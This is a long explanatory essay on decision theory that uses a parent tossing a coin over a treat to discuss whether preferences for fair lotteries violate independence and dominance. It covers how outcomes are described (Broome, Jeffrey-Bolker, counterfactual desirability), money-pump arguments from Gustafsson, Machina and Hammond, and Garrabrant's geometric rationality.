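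| Epstein and Segal | Expected utility for individuals; unanimity; mixture symmetry; preference for randomizing | Independence for society; ex post fairness | Yes, built in | Yes, in society's ranking |
| Fudenberg and Levine's weighted average | None; they offer it as an example with both kinds of fairness and state independence | Independence and correlation invariance | Yes, for fair coins | Yes |
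| Saito | Rationality; inequality aversion; two restricted forms of independence; his own dominance axiom | Full independence | Yes, built in | Yes, if δ is above 0 and inequality matters |
| Borah | Ordering; continuity; independence for comparable lotteries; consistent values | Full independence | Yes, built in | Yes, if values vary with her own outcome or she weights others' chances unevenly |

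## Whether a fair procedure is part of the outcome

So far we have described the parent's outcomes only by who gets the treat. A defender of expected utility can adopt Fleurbaey's suggestion that this description is incomplete, and treat getting the treat through a fair toss and getting it because the parent decided so as different outcomes with different utilities.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
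| Abigail wins after a fair toss | 10.1 |
| Benjamin wins after a fair toss | 10.1 |
| Abigail wins by decree | 10 |
| Benjamin wins by decree | 10 |

The toss has an expected utility of 10.1 and each decree has 10, so a parent who maximizes expected utility tosses the coin. She also respects dominance, because the toss is certain to give a result worth at least 10.1 and neither decree can.

The argument from independence no longer applies to the official either. It turned her toss into a gift to Ann by changing who wins on tails and leaving the result on heads alone. Under the new description, changing the winner on tails also changes the result on heads, because Ann's win on heads no longer follows a fair toss if she wins either way.

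In fact dominance now favours the coin. A parent with these utilities who gives the treat away by decree chooses a strictly dominated option.

### One ranking of lotteries, two sets of utilities

The parent's whole formula, V(p) = pa + (1 − p)b + kp(1 − p), fits this pattern, and in more than one way. She could add the same bonus, kp(1 − p), to both possible results of a draw. Or she could value the chance that the loser had, and add k/2 times that chance. The loser's chance is 1 − p if Abigail wins and p if Benjamin does, so the average bonus is

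p × (k/2)(1 − p) + (1 − p) × (k/2)p = kp(1 − p),

exactly as before. Take the earlier numbers, a = 0.2, b = 0 and k = 1, and a draw in which Abigail has an 80% chance.

| | Same bonus for both results | Bonus for the loser's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abigail wins the draw | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Benjamin wins the draw | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility of the draw | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Abigail wins by decree | 0.20 | 0.20 |

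With the first set of utilities, Benjamin winning the draw is worse than a decree for Abigail, so neither option dominates the other. With the second set, both results of the draw are better than the decree, so the draw strictly dominates the decree. But both sets rank all the parent's lotteries the same way. Her choices among lotteries therefore don't reveal how she ranks the finer outcomes, and that ranking is needed to determine which lotteries dominate others.

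### Broome on claims and on counting outcomes

The best-known version of the proposal comes from the philosopher John Broome, who offers both a theory of why a lottery can be fair and a rule for when two outcomes are different.

In Broome's theory, fairness requires that people with equal claims to a good be treated equally, but not that their claims be satisfied. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes two of his papers as saying that fairness is perfect if all the candidates get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be perfectly fair to Ann and Bob. It would also be a waste, so the official has a strong reason, separate from fairness, to give it to one of them. She then can't satisfy both claims equally, but she can give both patients an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for satisfying their claims.

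When claims differ in strength, Broome favours the proportional rule, which gives a claim twice as strong twice the chance. This rule is hard to apply, because officials would have to put a number on the strength of each claim before holding the lottery.

A different worry is that a chance of satisfaction is too poor a substitute to compete with actual satisfaction. On this view, lotteries should only break ties, and even a slight improvement in how well the result satisfies people's claims should outweigh any fairness in the draw. No table of utilities can represent this position, because the bonus for a fair toss would have to be positive but smaller than every possible difference between results, and no such real number exists. Someone who holds this view must give up the continuity axiom, whereas the parent with utilities of 10.1 and 10 can keep it.

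According to Broome's rule, as reported in *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015), the description of an outcome should include any property whose presence makes it rational to value the outcome differently. The restrictive form of the rule counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. Having had a fair chance is plausibly such a difference, but winning on a Tuesday is not, at least if nothing else depends on the day.

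Redescribing the outcomes can also defend utilitarianism against Diamond's objection. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, and being passed over without a chance harms the loser by 0.2.

| Option | Winner | Loser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decree | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A utilitarian who counts this harm prefers the toss. In their later paper on risk attitudes, Bradley and Stefánsson grant that counting it makes Diamond's judgement formally consistent with both utilitarianism and statewise dominance. They add that this leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction.

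### If any difference counts, the axioms forbid nothing

Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple seems to violate transitivity. But she could split each fruit into two outcomes, so that getting an apple instead of a banana is a different outcome from getting an apple instead of a cherry. Her three preferences then involve six different outcomes, so they no longer form a cycle. The same trick excuses any violation of dominance. If a gambler chooses a 10% chance of $100 over a 20% chance of $100, he can say that winning against longer odds is a better outcome.

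In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak presents this as one side of a dilemma for anyone who tries to turn all reasonable preferences into expected-utility preferences. If the outcomes are fine enough and nothing constrains their utilities, an observer can attribute many different utility functions and any probabilities to the agent. If the outcomes are too coarse or the constraints too tight, no consistent utilities exist.

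If every option has its own private outcomes, even the probabilities attributed to the parent become arbitrary. Each side of her fair coin contributes ½ × 10.1 = 5.05 to the value of the toss. An observer who insists that she thinks heads has a probability of ¾ can assign a utility of about 6.73 to the result on heads and 20.2 to the result on tails, so that each side still contributes 5.05. None of her other choices can prove him wrong, because those results occur in no other option.

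Buchak mainly argues against a more disciplined proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which applies to her own risk-weighted theory, a version of rank-dependent utility. Pettigrew takes all the outcomes of a gamble that have the same utility, calculates their combined contribution to its risk-weighted value, and divides by their total probability. The result is the utility of each of those outcomes *in that gamble*. Buchak accepts that this answers her earlier claim that no redescription could be both consistent and restrained. Her new objection concerns what the numbers mean, and she illustrates it with an agent who squares probabilities.

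| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Redescribed utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Redescribed utility if the original scale is 3 lower | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Redescribed utility if the original scale is 5 lower | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The redescribed utilities in the third row average to 4.14, the gamble's risk-weighted value, but the best outcome has the lowest utility. The original scale's zero is arbitrary, and shifting it can move the best outcome to the middle or back to the top without changing the agent's preferences among gambles. Buchak concludes that these utilities don't correspond to any recognizable feature of preference. They are also useless for testing dominance, which requires knowing which outcomes are better.

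Broome's rule is the natural reply to the objection that redescribing outcomes could justify any preference. It rules out the gambler's redescription, because longer odds give him no reason to value the same $100 more (unless he enjoys long shots, in which case the enjoyment is part of what he gets). It also rules out the observer's assignment of 6.73 to heads and 20.2 to tails on a fair coin, since nothing justifies the parent in caring three times as much about tails.

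A drawback of Broome's rule is that nobody can tell whether a person's preferences are consistent until someone has decided which differences are worth caring about. Economists usually treat the axioms as purely formal, so that people may want anything as long as their preferences are consistent. Peitler, who thinks that fairness doesn't require equal chances, could reject the parent's redescription for that reason and say she violates dominance, while Diamond could accept it and say she doesn't. Dominance can't settle this disagreement, which is about fairness.

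### Lotteries that cannot exist

Redescription also creates a problem for the theorems meant to support expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every probability distribution on the outcomes. One of these gives the outcome "Abigail wins after a toss that gave both children an equal chance" with probability 1. But if Abigail is certain to win, Benjamin has no chance, so the lottery contradicts the description of its own outcome.

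Savage's theory has the same problem with acts, because Savage assumes that any assignment of consequences to states is an act the agent can rank. Consider an act that yields "Abigail wins, but Benjamin would have won on tails" on both sides of the coin. If the coin lands tails, this consequence requires both Abigail and Benjamin to win, which is impossible. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Broome notes that his proposal conflicts with Savage's assumption, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption.

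Impossible lotteries matter because the theorems use lotteries to measure utility. To measure how much better a fair-toss win is than a decree, the usual method is to mix the fair-toss win with a bad outcome until the mixture is exactly as good as the decree. If the bad outcome is that nobody gets the treat, with utility 0, the mixture should give "Abigail wins after a fair toss" a probability of 10/10.1, or about 99%. But in that lottery Abigail has a 99% chance of getting the treat and Benjamin has none, so there was no fair toss.

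Mixing only in ways that keep the children's chances equal partly solves this problem. The parent can spin a wheel that cancels the treat 1% of the time and otherwise toss a fair coin for it, which gives each child a 49.5% chance. If she finds this about as good as a decree, her choice shows, using a lottery that can actually be run, that the fairness of the toss is worth about 1% of the treat's value to her. But this method measures only the average utility of the two fair-toss results. It can't separate the utility of Abigail winning from that of Benjamin winning, which is the same limitation that let two sets of utilities fit the formula V.

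A defender can fill the gap by appealing to judgements that no choice could express. The parent may be able to judge that Abigail's winning a fair toss is better than her winning by decree, even though the parent can never choose "Abigail wins a fair toss" as a certainty. She can easily understand the comparison when she looks back on a settled case. This reply suits philosophers, most of whom regard preferences as judgements. It is less help to an economist who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, because many of the comparisons the theorem relies on would then have no basis in behaviour.

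### When the coin itself has value

The third objection is that a utility for "wins after a fair toss" depends on how the probabilities came about, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework doesn't allow. They identify a lottery with its probabilities and treat the coins and wheels that generate them only as measuring instruments. But if the parent likes coins, using one changes the value being measured. Suppose she would rather stake Abigail's treat on heads than on rain tomorrow. She may think heads is more likely, or she may value a treat more when it's won by a coin toss, and we can't tell which from her choice.

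One could let utility depend on the lottery as well as the result, and write the value of P as

Σ P(x)u(x, P).

Without further restrictions, this formula can fit any ranking of lotteries that some function V represents. Setting u(x, P) = V(P) for every x reproduces the ranking, because the average of a constant is that constant. Bradley and Stefánsson's later theory, which treats chances themselves as goods, has this general form. They concede that it may permit too much without added constraints, which they leave for another occasion.

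A more developed alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Jeffrey drops the division between states, acts and outcomes. An agent has preferences over propositions, such as "the parent tosses a coin" or "Abigail wins and the parent tossed a coin", and both probability and desirability apply to all of them. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the possible worlds w in which it is true:

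Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × Prob(w given A).

Bolker proved that preferences fit this formula if they are complete, transitive and continuous, the propositions are rich enough to allow endless subdivision, and two further axioms hold:

- Averaging: if two propositions can't both be true, then "one or the other" ranks between them, or level with them if they tie.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good and incompatible. If joining each of them by "or" to some better or worse proposition C, incompatible with both, gives two equally good results, then the same is true for every such C.

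Averaging means that no proposition is better than the best way it could come true. Impartiality tests whether two propositions are equally probable. If A were more likely than B, C would be less likely given "A or C" than given "B or C", so the two disjunctions would differ in value.

None of this requires impossible lotteries. "Abigail wins and the parent tossed a fair coin" only has to be a proposition with some positive probability, and nobody has to be able to guarantee it. The value of tossing is then

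Des(toss) = ½ Des(Abigail wins and toss) + ½ Des(Benjamin wins and toss) = 10.1.

The parent obeys Averaging as long as she distinguishes "Abigail wins and toss" from "Abigail wins and no toss". If she judged them equally good, and likewise for Benjamin, Jeffrey's theory would rule out her preference just as expected utility does.

Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however finely one divides a proposition. The value of the toss is the same whether one calculates it from the two possible winners or from a longer list that includes which way up the coin started, as long as each item has its correct desirability. In Savage's theory, the recommended act can depend on how finely the problem is described.

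The drawback is that preferences no longer fix probabilities completely. Suppose two possibilities each have a probability of ½ and desirabilities of 1 and −1. Multiply each probability by 1 + Des/2 and divide each desirability by the same number. The probabilities become ¾ and ¼, and the desirabilities become ⅔ and −2. Their average is still 0, and if one divides the possibilities further, the same operation preserves the ranking of every proposition. So an agent with these preferences might believe that the good possibility has a probability of ½ or ¾, and her preferences would not show which. This is much less freedom than Buchak's observer had, since all the probabilities must change together according to one formula, but it is still a real loss for anyone who wants to infer a person's beliefs from her choices.

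### The value of what might have happened

Calling an outcome "fair" doesn't explain what is fair about it. Bradley and Stefánsson raise this objection to Broome's approach in *Counterfactual Desirability*. They want the structure of the lottery to show why Ann's getting the kidney by lot differs from her getting it by decree. They propose that the value of what happens can depend on what would have happened if a chance event had gone the other way.

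To model this, they add counterfactual propositions to Jeffrey's theory. A basic possibility, previously a single world, now specifies the actual world and the world that would be actual under each of a set of suppositions, such as the coin's landing tails. The parent's toss becomes the proposition "Abigail wins if heads, and Benjamin wins if tails", and her values might be these.

| What happens | What would have happened on the other side | Value |
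|---|---|---|
| Heads, Abigail wins | Benjamin wins | 10.1 |
| Heads, Abigail wins | Abigail wins | 10 |
| Tails, Benjamin wins | Abigail wins | 10.1 |
| Tails, Benjamin wins | Benjamin wins | 10 |

The toss is an even mixture of the first and third rows, so it is worth 10.1. A decree for Abigail is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and, by symmetry, 10 if it lands tails. The contradictory act from Savage's theory can't arise, because each possibility specifies both what happens on heads and what happens on tails.

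This is close to Borah's concern for counterfactuals, but it covers a parent who gets nothing herself. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) argues that such dependence between actual and possible results is central to common intuitions about fair chances.

Two assumptions of expected utility must be given up. One is separability, which says that an agent comparing two options can ignore the states in which they give the same result. In the new framework, this means that the value of what would happen on tails can't depend on what would happen on heads. The parent's preferences violate this. Having Benjamin rather than Abigail win on tails raises the value from 10 to 10.1 if Abigail wins on heads, but lowers it from 10.1 to 10 if Benjamin wins on heads.

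The other is what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. This view underlies the familiar defence of independence, given by the economist Paul Samuelson, that heads and tails never happen together. Broome thinks this defence creates at least a presumption in favour of separability.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that neither assumption implies the other. A parent might always think it good that Benjamin would win on tails, whoever wins on heads. Her values for heads and tails are separable, since they add up. But when the coin has landed heads, she still cares about what tails would have brought, so she rejects ethical actualism. Conversely, someone who cares only about what actually happens may care about a counterfactual because it is informative. If a prize is in one of two boxes, learning that she would find it if she opened the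 left box tells her where it is.

Bradley and Stefánsson also use the boxes to argue against expected utility in general. They prove that, in their framework, expected utility requires facts about what would happen under incompatible suppositions to be probabilistically independent. But anyone who knows there is exactly one prize, and learns that opening one box would reveal it, should be certain that opening the other would not. They infer that rationality can't require expected utility.

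A follower of Savage can answer that Savage never meant his theory for such cases. Savage would make the location of the prize a state of the world and stipulate what each act yields in each state, so there would be no counterfactuals to be uncertain about. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this concedes the main point, because a theory that excludes dependence on counterfactuals also excludes the cases Allais and Diamond described. Their own framework covers both cases: in Allais's, winning nothing is worse if another choice would have guaranteed a prize, and in Diamond's, losing is less bad if the coin could have favoured the loser. Broome instead has to add regret to the description of the outcome in Allais's case and fairness in Diamond's.

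Still, it can be true that Benjamin would have got the treat under other circumstances even when the procedure is unfair. Suppose the parent gives Abigail the treat on a whim. Perhaps Benjamin would have got it if he had walked in first, or if the parent had slept better. That doesn't make the whim fair, so the theory needs a reason why the coin's landing differently matters and the parent's sleeping better doesn't. Bradley and Stefánsson describe their explanation as partial because they don't offer a philosophical account of why counterfactuals have moral value. The framework also has no built-in preference for equality. With ten numbered tickets, a parent can value the number of other tickets on which Benjamin would have won, but she can also value only whether ticket seven was his. Something like Broome's theory of claims is needed to explain why particular counterfactuals matter, and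 the counterfactual model then shows how that reason affects the value of the toss.

### What the choice of description settles

Whether the parent violates dominance depends on what counts as part of an outcome. Her preference violates it if outcomes include only who wins, but not if they also include the procedure, even though her choices are the same in both cases. A critic who wants to use dominance against her must therefore first show that Benjamin's chance is no reason to value the result differently. Showing that would already refute her, without any appeal to dominance.

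Even so, some redescriptions are better than others. Much depends on whether an outcome keeps the same value when it appears in different lotteries. Suppose the parent would pay up to $10 to replace a decree for Abigail with a fair toss, and that she values small sums in proportion to their size. She is then offered a device that gives Abigail the treat outright half the time and holds the fair toss the other half. If "wins after a fair toss" is one outcome with a fixed utility of 10.1, the device is worth 10.05 and she should pay $5 to replace the decree with it. If she cares about overall chances, as the formula V assumes, Abigail's chance is ¾ and the fairness bonus is ¾ of what a fair toss gives, so she should pay $7.50. If she pays nothing, she may think that a draw weighted towards Abigail is no fairer than a decree. Each answer fits some intelligible view of fairness. But a defender's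 account can be tested against her answer only if it names the outcomes beforehand. Inventing an outcome afterwards to match her answer explains nothing.

Her reason should also let us predict when the bonus changes. If the reason is Benjamin's claim to the treat, the bonus should remain when a die replaces the coin, but disappear if Benjamin is allergic to chocolate. If the bonus depended on the year the coin was minted, her reason would look like an excuse. If she refused to toss again after Benjamin lost, that would be some evidence that she counts the first toss as part of the result.

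Some evidence doesn't involve lotteries. One could ask the parent about a treat that her own mother gave to one of two children thirty years ago, and whether she would rather learn that a coin toss had decided who got it. If she would, and would feel the same about a toss that nobody had witnessed, she seems to value the history itself. If she doesn't care how that treat was allocated but still insists on tossing a coin today, it is unclear how the extra 0.1 could be part of her outcomes, and the charge that she violates dominance is harder to answer.

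## When such preferences can be exploited

A critic of the parent can set aside the dispute about outcomes and ask whether her preference for a toss could lose her money. Philosophers and economists test preferences for this with money pumps. In the classic example, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds A, pays a little to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back, so she has what she started with but less money. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson turns such examples into a general test in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Preferences fail the test if, in some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent who has them would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

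### Paying for one toss

The parent in the earlier example ranks the two children's wins equally and would pay up to $10 to replace an outright gift to Abigail with a fair coin toss. The parent would pay up to $7.50 to replace it with a draw that gives one child a 75% chance. Abigail is about to get the treat when a seller offers a coin toss for $1, and the parent accepts.

If the coin lands heads, Abigail gets the treat anyway and the parent is $1 poorer. If it lands tails, Benjamin gets it, which the parent considers just as good, and she is again $1 poorer. By her own ranking of sure outcomes, she would have done better to refuse in either case.

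The parent's $1 payment is a loss only if an outcome consists of just who gets the treat and how much money she has. If the fairness of the toss is also part of the outcome, she paid $1 for something worth $10 to her, much as a concertgoer pays for a performance and owns nothing afterwards. Violating dominance cost her $1, but the trade doesn't show that she was wrong to pay it.

The trade isn't exploitation by Gustafsson's definition either. He calls one prospect a "souring" of another if the two are identical except that the first is certain to be worse in some respect the agent cares about, such as money. A seller exploits an agent if the agent ends up with a souring of what she would have had by refusing every offer. A toss minus $1 is not a souring of an outright gift to Abigail, because Benjamin might win the toss.

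### Selling the same toss again

The seller makes more money by coming back after the toss. Suppose Abigail wins, and before the parent hands over the treat the seller offers another toss for $1. If the parent considers only what can still happen, she is back where she began, with Abigail about to get the treat and Benjamin without a chance, so she pays. She would also pay if Benjamin had won, since Abigail would then have no chance. Choosing without regard to risks already run is history-independence. Economists call it consequentialism, and Gustafsson calls his version Decision-Tree Separability.

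Only the last toss decides who gets the treat, so paying for more tosses still leaves each child with a half chance. At $1 each, one toss is worth $9 more to the parent than giving the treat outright to Abigail, five tosses are worth $5 more, and eleven are worth $1 less. Yet each toss seems worth more than $1 to her when she buys it. If the first toss was free, buying even one more fails Gustafsson's test, because she ends up with a fair toss minus $1 when she could have had the fair toss for free.

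Looking ahead helps the parent if she knows when the offers will end. Suppose there will be exactly ten, starting from the planned gift to Abigail. At the tenth offer, one child will be certain to get the treat, so the parent will buy the toss. At the ninth, she can see that the tenth toss will decide who gets the treat anyway, so buying now would cost $1 and change nothing. The same is true of every earlier offer, so she refuses the first nine and pays $1 for the tenth.

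A parent who makes a plan at the start and holds to it also pays $1. She buys the first toss and refuses the next nine. She gets the same lottery at the same price as the parent with foresight, but she has to refuse tosses she would have bought if they had come first.

Foresight protects the parent less when she doesn't know which offer is the last. Suppose that after each offer there is a 50% chance of another, and she expects to buy every toss offered later. If she also buys this one, she gets a fair draw worth $10 and pays $2 in fees on average, which leaves $8. If she skips it, the child who is ahead has a 75% chance of getting the treat, which is worth $7.50 to her, and her fees average $1, which leaves $6.50. So she buys every time and pays twice as much on average as the planner. If the offers never ended, a parent who always bought would never hand over the treat. Gustafsson argues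 that foresight cannot justify accepting every offer in an endless series if doing so leaves the agent worse off.

### The child who wants another toss

In Machina's story, as retold in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997), the losing child plays the seller's role. Before the toss, the mother announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads. Benjamin knows that his mother prefers a toss to an outright gift, so he suggests that she toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

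Her refusal follows from the formula if she applies it to the chances the children had before the first toss. Benjamin would have received the treat on tails, so her options after heads are as follows.

| After heads, the mother | Abigail's chance before the first toss | Value of the whole draw |
|---|---|---|
| gives Abigail the treat | 50% | $10.00 |
| tosses again | 25% | $7.50 |
| gives Benjamin the treat | 0% | $0.00 |

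Benjamin is in effect asking for a three-in-four chance. The mother would refuse a free second toss and would pay up to $2.50 to avoid one.

Machina generalized this answer to agents who violate independence for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes him as saying that such an agent feels a risk she has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. According to Dekel and colleagues, the agent derives her later preferences from her original ones by taking into account the risks she has borne, so her later choices always agree with her plan.

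The mother's answer relies on what she would have done on tails, which nobody will observe. Wakker considers an agent who likes randomizing between X and Y. After a coin lands on either side, the agent can choose X, Y or a fresh toss between them. Three plans are equally good at the start: X on heads and Y on tails, the reverse, or a fresh toss after either result. After heads, the agent can therefore justify any of the three choices by assuming it would have made the matching choice on tails. Wakker expects some readers to object that these assumed choices are "vacuous promises" about events the agent knows did not occur.

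The objection is serious for the parent. Suppose she secretly wants Abigail to win. If the coin lands heads, she gives Abigail the treat and says Benjamin would have had it on tails. If it lands tails, she gives Abigail the treat and says Benjamin would have had it on heads. Each explanation describes a fair draw, yet Benjamin never had a chance. The mother in Machina's story avoids this by announcing beforehand who wins on each side of the coin. Wakker treats the announcement as a commitment that comes from outside the theory of risk and is motivated by equity. If that is right, Machina's example supports history-dependent choice more strongly for parents who have made a promise than for gamblers who haven't.

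### Hammond's theorem

Machina was answering an argument that agents who violate independence cannot carry out their own plans. Its main result comes from the economist Peter Hammond. Consider two situations. In one, the agent chooses between lotteries P and Q. In the other, she faces this choice only if an event with probability α occurs, and otherwise gets lottery R. The argument makes three assumptions:

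- History-independence: she makes the same choice between P and Q in both situations.
- Dynamic consistency: she carries out whichever plan she considered best at the start.
- Reduction: she ranks plans only by the overall probabilities that they give to final outcomes.

Suppose she chooses P in the first situation. By history-independence, she also chooses P if she reaches the choice in the second. By dynamic consistency, planning to choose P was at least as good as planning to choose Q. By reduction, αP + (1 − α)R is at least as good as αQ + (1 − α)R, as independence requires. If her preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, she maximizes expected utility.

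The parent cannot satisfy all three assumptions. When her only choice is between a toss and a gift to Abigail, she tosses. If she faces the same choice after a coin that would have given Benjamin the win on tails has landed heads, her original ranking favours the gift. Wakker reports that economists have tried giving up each assumption. Karni and Safra give up dynamic consistency and let agents predict their own departures from a plan. Grant, Kajii and Polak give up reduction. The most common response, which Machina shares with the philosopher Edward McClennen, is to give up history-independence.

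Machina objects that history-independence already assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Anyone who violates independence thinks that the value of a result on heads can depend on what would have happened on tails, and history-independence requires her to drop that view once the coin has landed. Gul and Lantto find this objection compelling. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, adds that Hammond derived independence from history-independence and dynamic consistency together, so an agent who gives up history-independence can violate independence and still follow through on all her plans.

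Gul and Lantto then propose a weaker requirement, to which Machina's reply doesn't apply. Suppose an agent considered some lottery best at the start, and later faces a choice that includes it and contains nothing that was unavailable before. They require that choosing the lottery now be one of her best continuations. Her best option is still there and she has gained no new ones, so she can be neither disappointed nor elated.

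The mother violates even this requirement. A fair toss was her best lottery at the start. After heads she can still choose one, and all her other options were also available at the start. But she rejects another toss because it would give Benjamin a 75% chance overall. She also cannot decide what to do on heads without knowing what she would do on tails. "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" is a best plan, and so is the reverse, but combining the heads part of one with the tails part of the other can give Abigail the treat whichever way the coin lands.

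Gul and Lantto prove that, for dynamically consistent agents whose preferences are continuous and respect dominance, their requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which rules out any preference for mixing. In a footnote, they say that arguments like that of Machina's mother seem closely tied to fairness in allocating an indivisible prize, and may matter less to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. This excludes the mother from their theory without showing that she is irrational, since the first toss disappointed Benjamin, not her.

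In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson defend her preference directly. They report that most decision theorists think a rational agent should be sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her later choices and treats them as constraints on what she can do now. Such an agent can justify violating independence only if history-independence or reduction fails. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that both can reasonably fail for someone who values people's chances in themselves, because those chances are objective features of her situation.

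They also point out that a taste for randomizing can make an agent averse to information. Suppose someone offers to tell the parent how the coin will land before she assigns a side to each child. If she listens, assigning the sides amounts to choosing the winner. She will therefore turn down free information, which expected-utility maximizers have no reason to do when only the final allocation matters to them. Her refusal seems quite sensible for a parent trying to run a fair draw, though such behaviour sounds strange in general.

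### Paying the seller to leave

*On The Independence Axiom* holds that an agent who predicts her own choices is immune to money pumps even if she violates independence, because she never forms a plan that she will later abandon. Gustafsson's central argument for independence contradicts this by describing an agent who foresees everything, keeps to her plan and still pays for what she could have had for free.

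His argument applies to the parent as follows. She already has a free, fair coin toss that will give Abigail the treat on heads and Benjamin the treat on tails. The seller announces that if the coin lands tails, he will offer a second toss for $1. If she pays him $2 now, he will promise not to make that offer.

Assume the parent is history-independent. She knows that after tails she will compare a certain win for Benjamin with a fresh toss, and that she will buy the toss. If she pays the seller nothing now, Abigail's overall chance is therefore ½ + ¼ = ¾. This draw is worth $7.50 and her expected fee is $0.50, for a net value of $7. If she pays $2 now, she keeps the fair toss, for a net value of $8, so she pays. She could have kept the fair toss without paying if she could have trusted herself to refuse the second one.

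Gustafsson uses this kind of case against the weakest version of independence, which forbids only reversals of strict preference. The parent's preferences include such a reversal. With k = 1, she prefers a fresh toss to a certain win for Benjamin (0.25 against 0). But if Abigail wins on heads, the parent prefers a certain win for Benjamin on tails to a fresh toss on tails (0.25 against 0.1875).

The argument also depends on the principle that if preferences force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Few parents ever meet a seller like this one, so someone who thinks a preference is reasonable if it works well in the situations people actually face can accept the calculation and keep the preference.

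Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, defends people who dislike unknown probabilities against the standard argument. Dynamic consistency is about plans, and people plan for the contingencies they have in mind, which may not be the ones in a theorist's diagram. By the same reasoning, a parent who never expected a second offer had no plan for it, so she breaks no plan by accepting. This doesn't excuse Gustafsson's parent, who knows the whole arrangement in advance.

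If the parent slightly favours Abigail and her preferences are history-independent, she can't follow through on a coin toss, even with no seller to exploit her. Once the coin has landed and she has no more coins to toss, she gives Abigail the treat whatever the result. If she foresees this, she won't give up anything for a toss that doesn't bind her. With the earlier values (a = 0.2, b = 0 and k = 1), however, she would give up as much as 0.15 to have a neighbour hold the treat and hand it to the winner, since a binding toss is worth 0.35 to her and giving Abigail the treat outright is worth 0.2.

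### Whether she can refuse the second toss

After tails, Machina's mother refuses the second toss because it would give Abigail a 75% chance overall. She does this without needing a neighbour or paying the seller to leave. McClennen calls the general policy of sticking to one's original plan resolute choice. Gustafsson argues that this policy cannot rescue preferences that violate independence, because every account of how an agent can be resolute is implausible.

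She might refuse the second toss while still preferring it, all things considered. Gustafsson thinks this choice is irrational. The plan served her ends when she made it, but it no longer does if she would now rather do something else. If she instead changes her preference when she adopts the plan, she escapes the seller only by abandoning the preference that the argument was meant to discredit. If making a plan leaves her *unable* to accept the second toss, she had an option at the start that the original problem didn't contain, and making this option costly restores the problem. Under a more modest rule, she follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, but this doesn't protect her from a toss that she does prefer.

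The remaining possibility is that she cares about the past for its own sake. Gustafsson discusses agents who care about having stuck to a plan, or about not having been a money pump. He thinks both concerns are irrational, because having made a decision is no reason to act on it now, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

The mother has a better reason than either of these. She refuses Benjamin because another toss would be unfair to Abigail, which would be true even if the mother had never made a plan or heard of money pumps. Similarly, someone who has repaid a loan can refuse to repay it again without committing the sunk cost fallacy. What people have already received often affects what others still owe them, and a fair chance at a treat may count as something received.

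Gustafsson can accept this and still defend independence, because his rule for telling outcomes apart is close to Broome's. If the mother can reasonably care that Benjamin had a chance, her preferences don't violate independence. If she can't reasonably care about that, she has no good reason to refuse the second toss. So we can't use the money pump to decide whether Benjamin's chance matters. The money pump does rule out valuing a fair toss before it happens but giving it no weight afterwards.

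### Garrabrant's couple

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant defends preferences like the parent's under the name geometric rationality. He describes an agent by several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1 and each with a weight. To evaluate a lottery, one calculates its expected utility under each function and then takes the weighted geometric mean:

value of P = E[U₁]^w₁ × E[U₂]^w₂ × … × E[Uₙ]^wₙ,

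where the weights add up to 1. With a single utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. With two functions of equal weight, it ranks lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities.

In Garrabrant's example, the agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, in which case they will move there. They have to decide where to go if the offer doesn't come. The following utilities fit the story.

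| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.426 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

In a choice between the two eastern cities alone, the couple prefer Boston. As a fallback to California they prefer Atlanta, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants and it is Alice's turn. This preference violates strict dominance, because both policies give an 80% chance of California but only the policy with Boston as the fallback guarantees an outcome at least as good as Boston. With these utilities, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is more than one in nine but short of certainty.

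If Alice and Bob are history-independent, a seller can charge them twice. Suppose their current policy is California with Boston as the fallback, and they pay a small amount to make Atlanta the fallback. When the job offer doesn't come, they face a plain choice between Atlanta and Boston, so they pay again to switch back to Boston. They end up with their original policy and less money. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a money pump with the same two payments.

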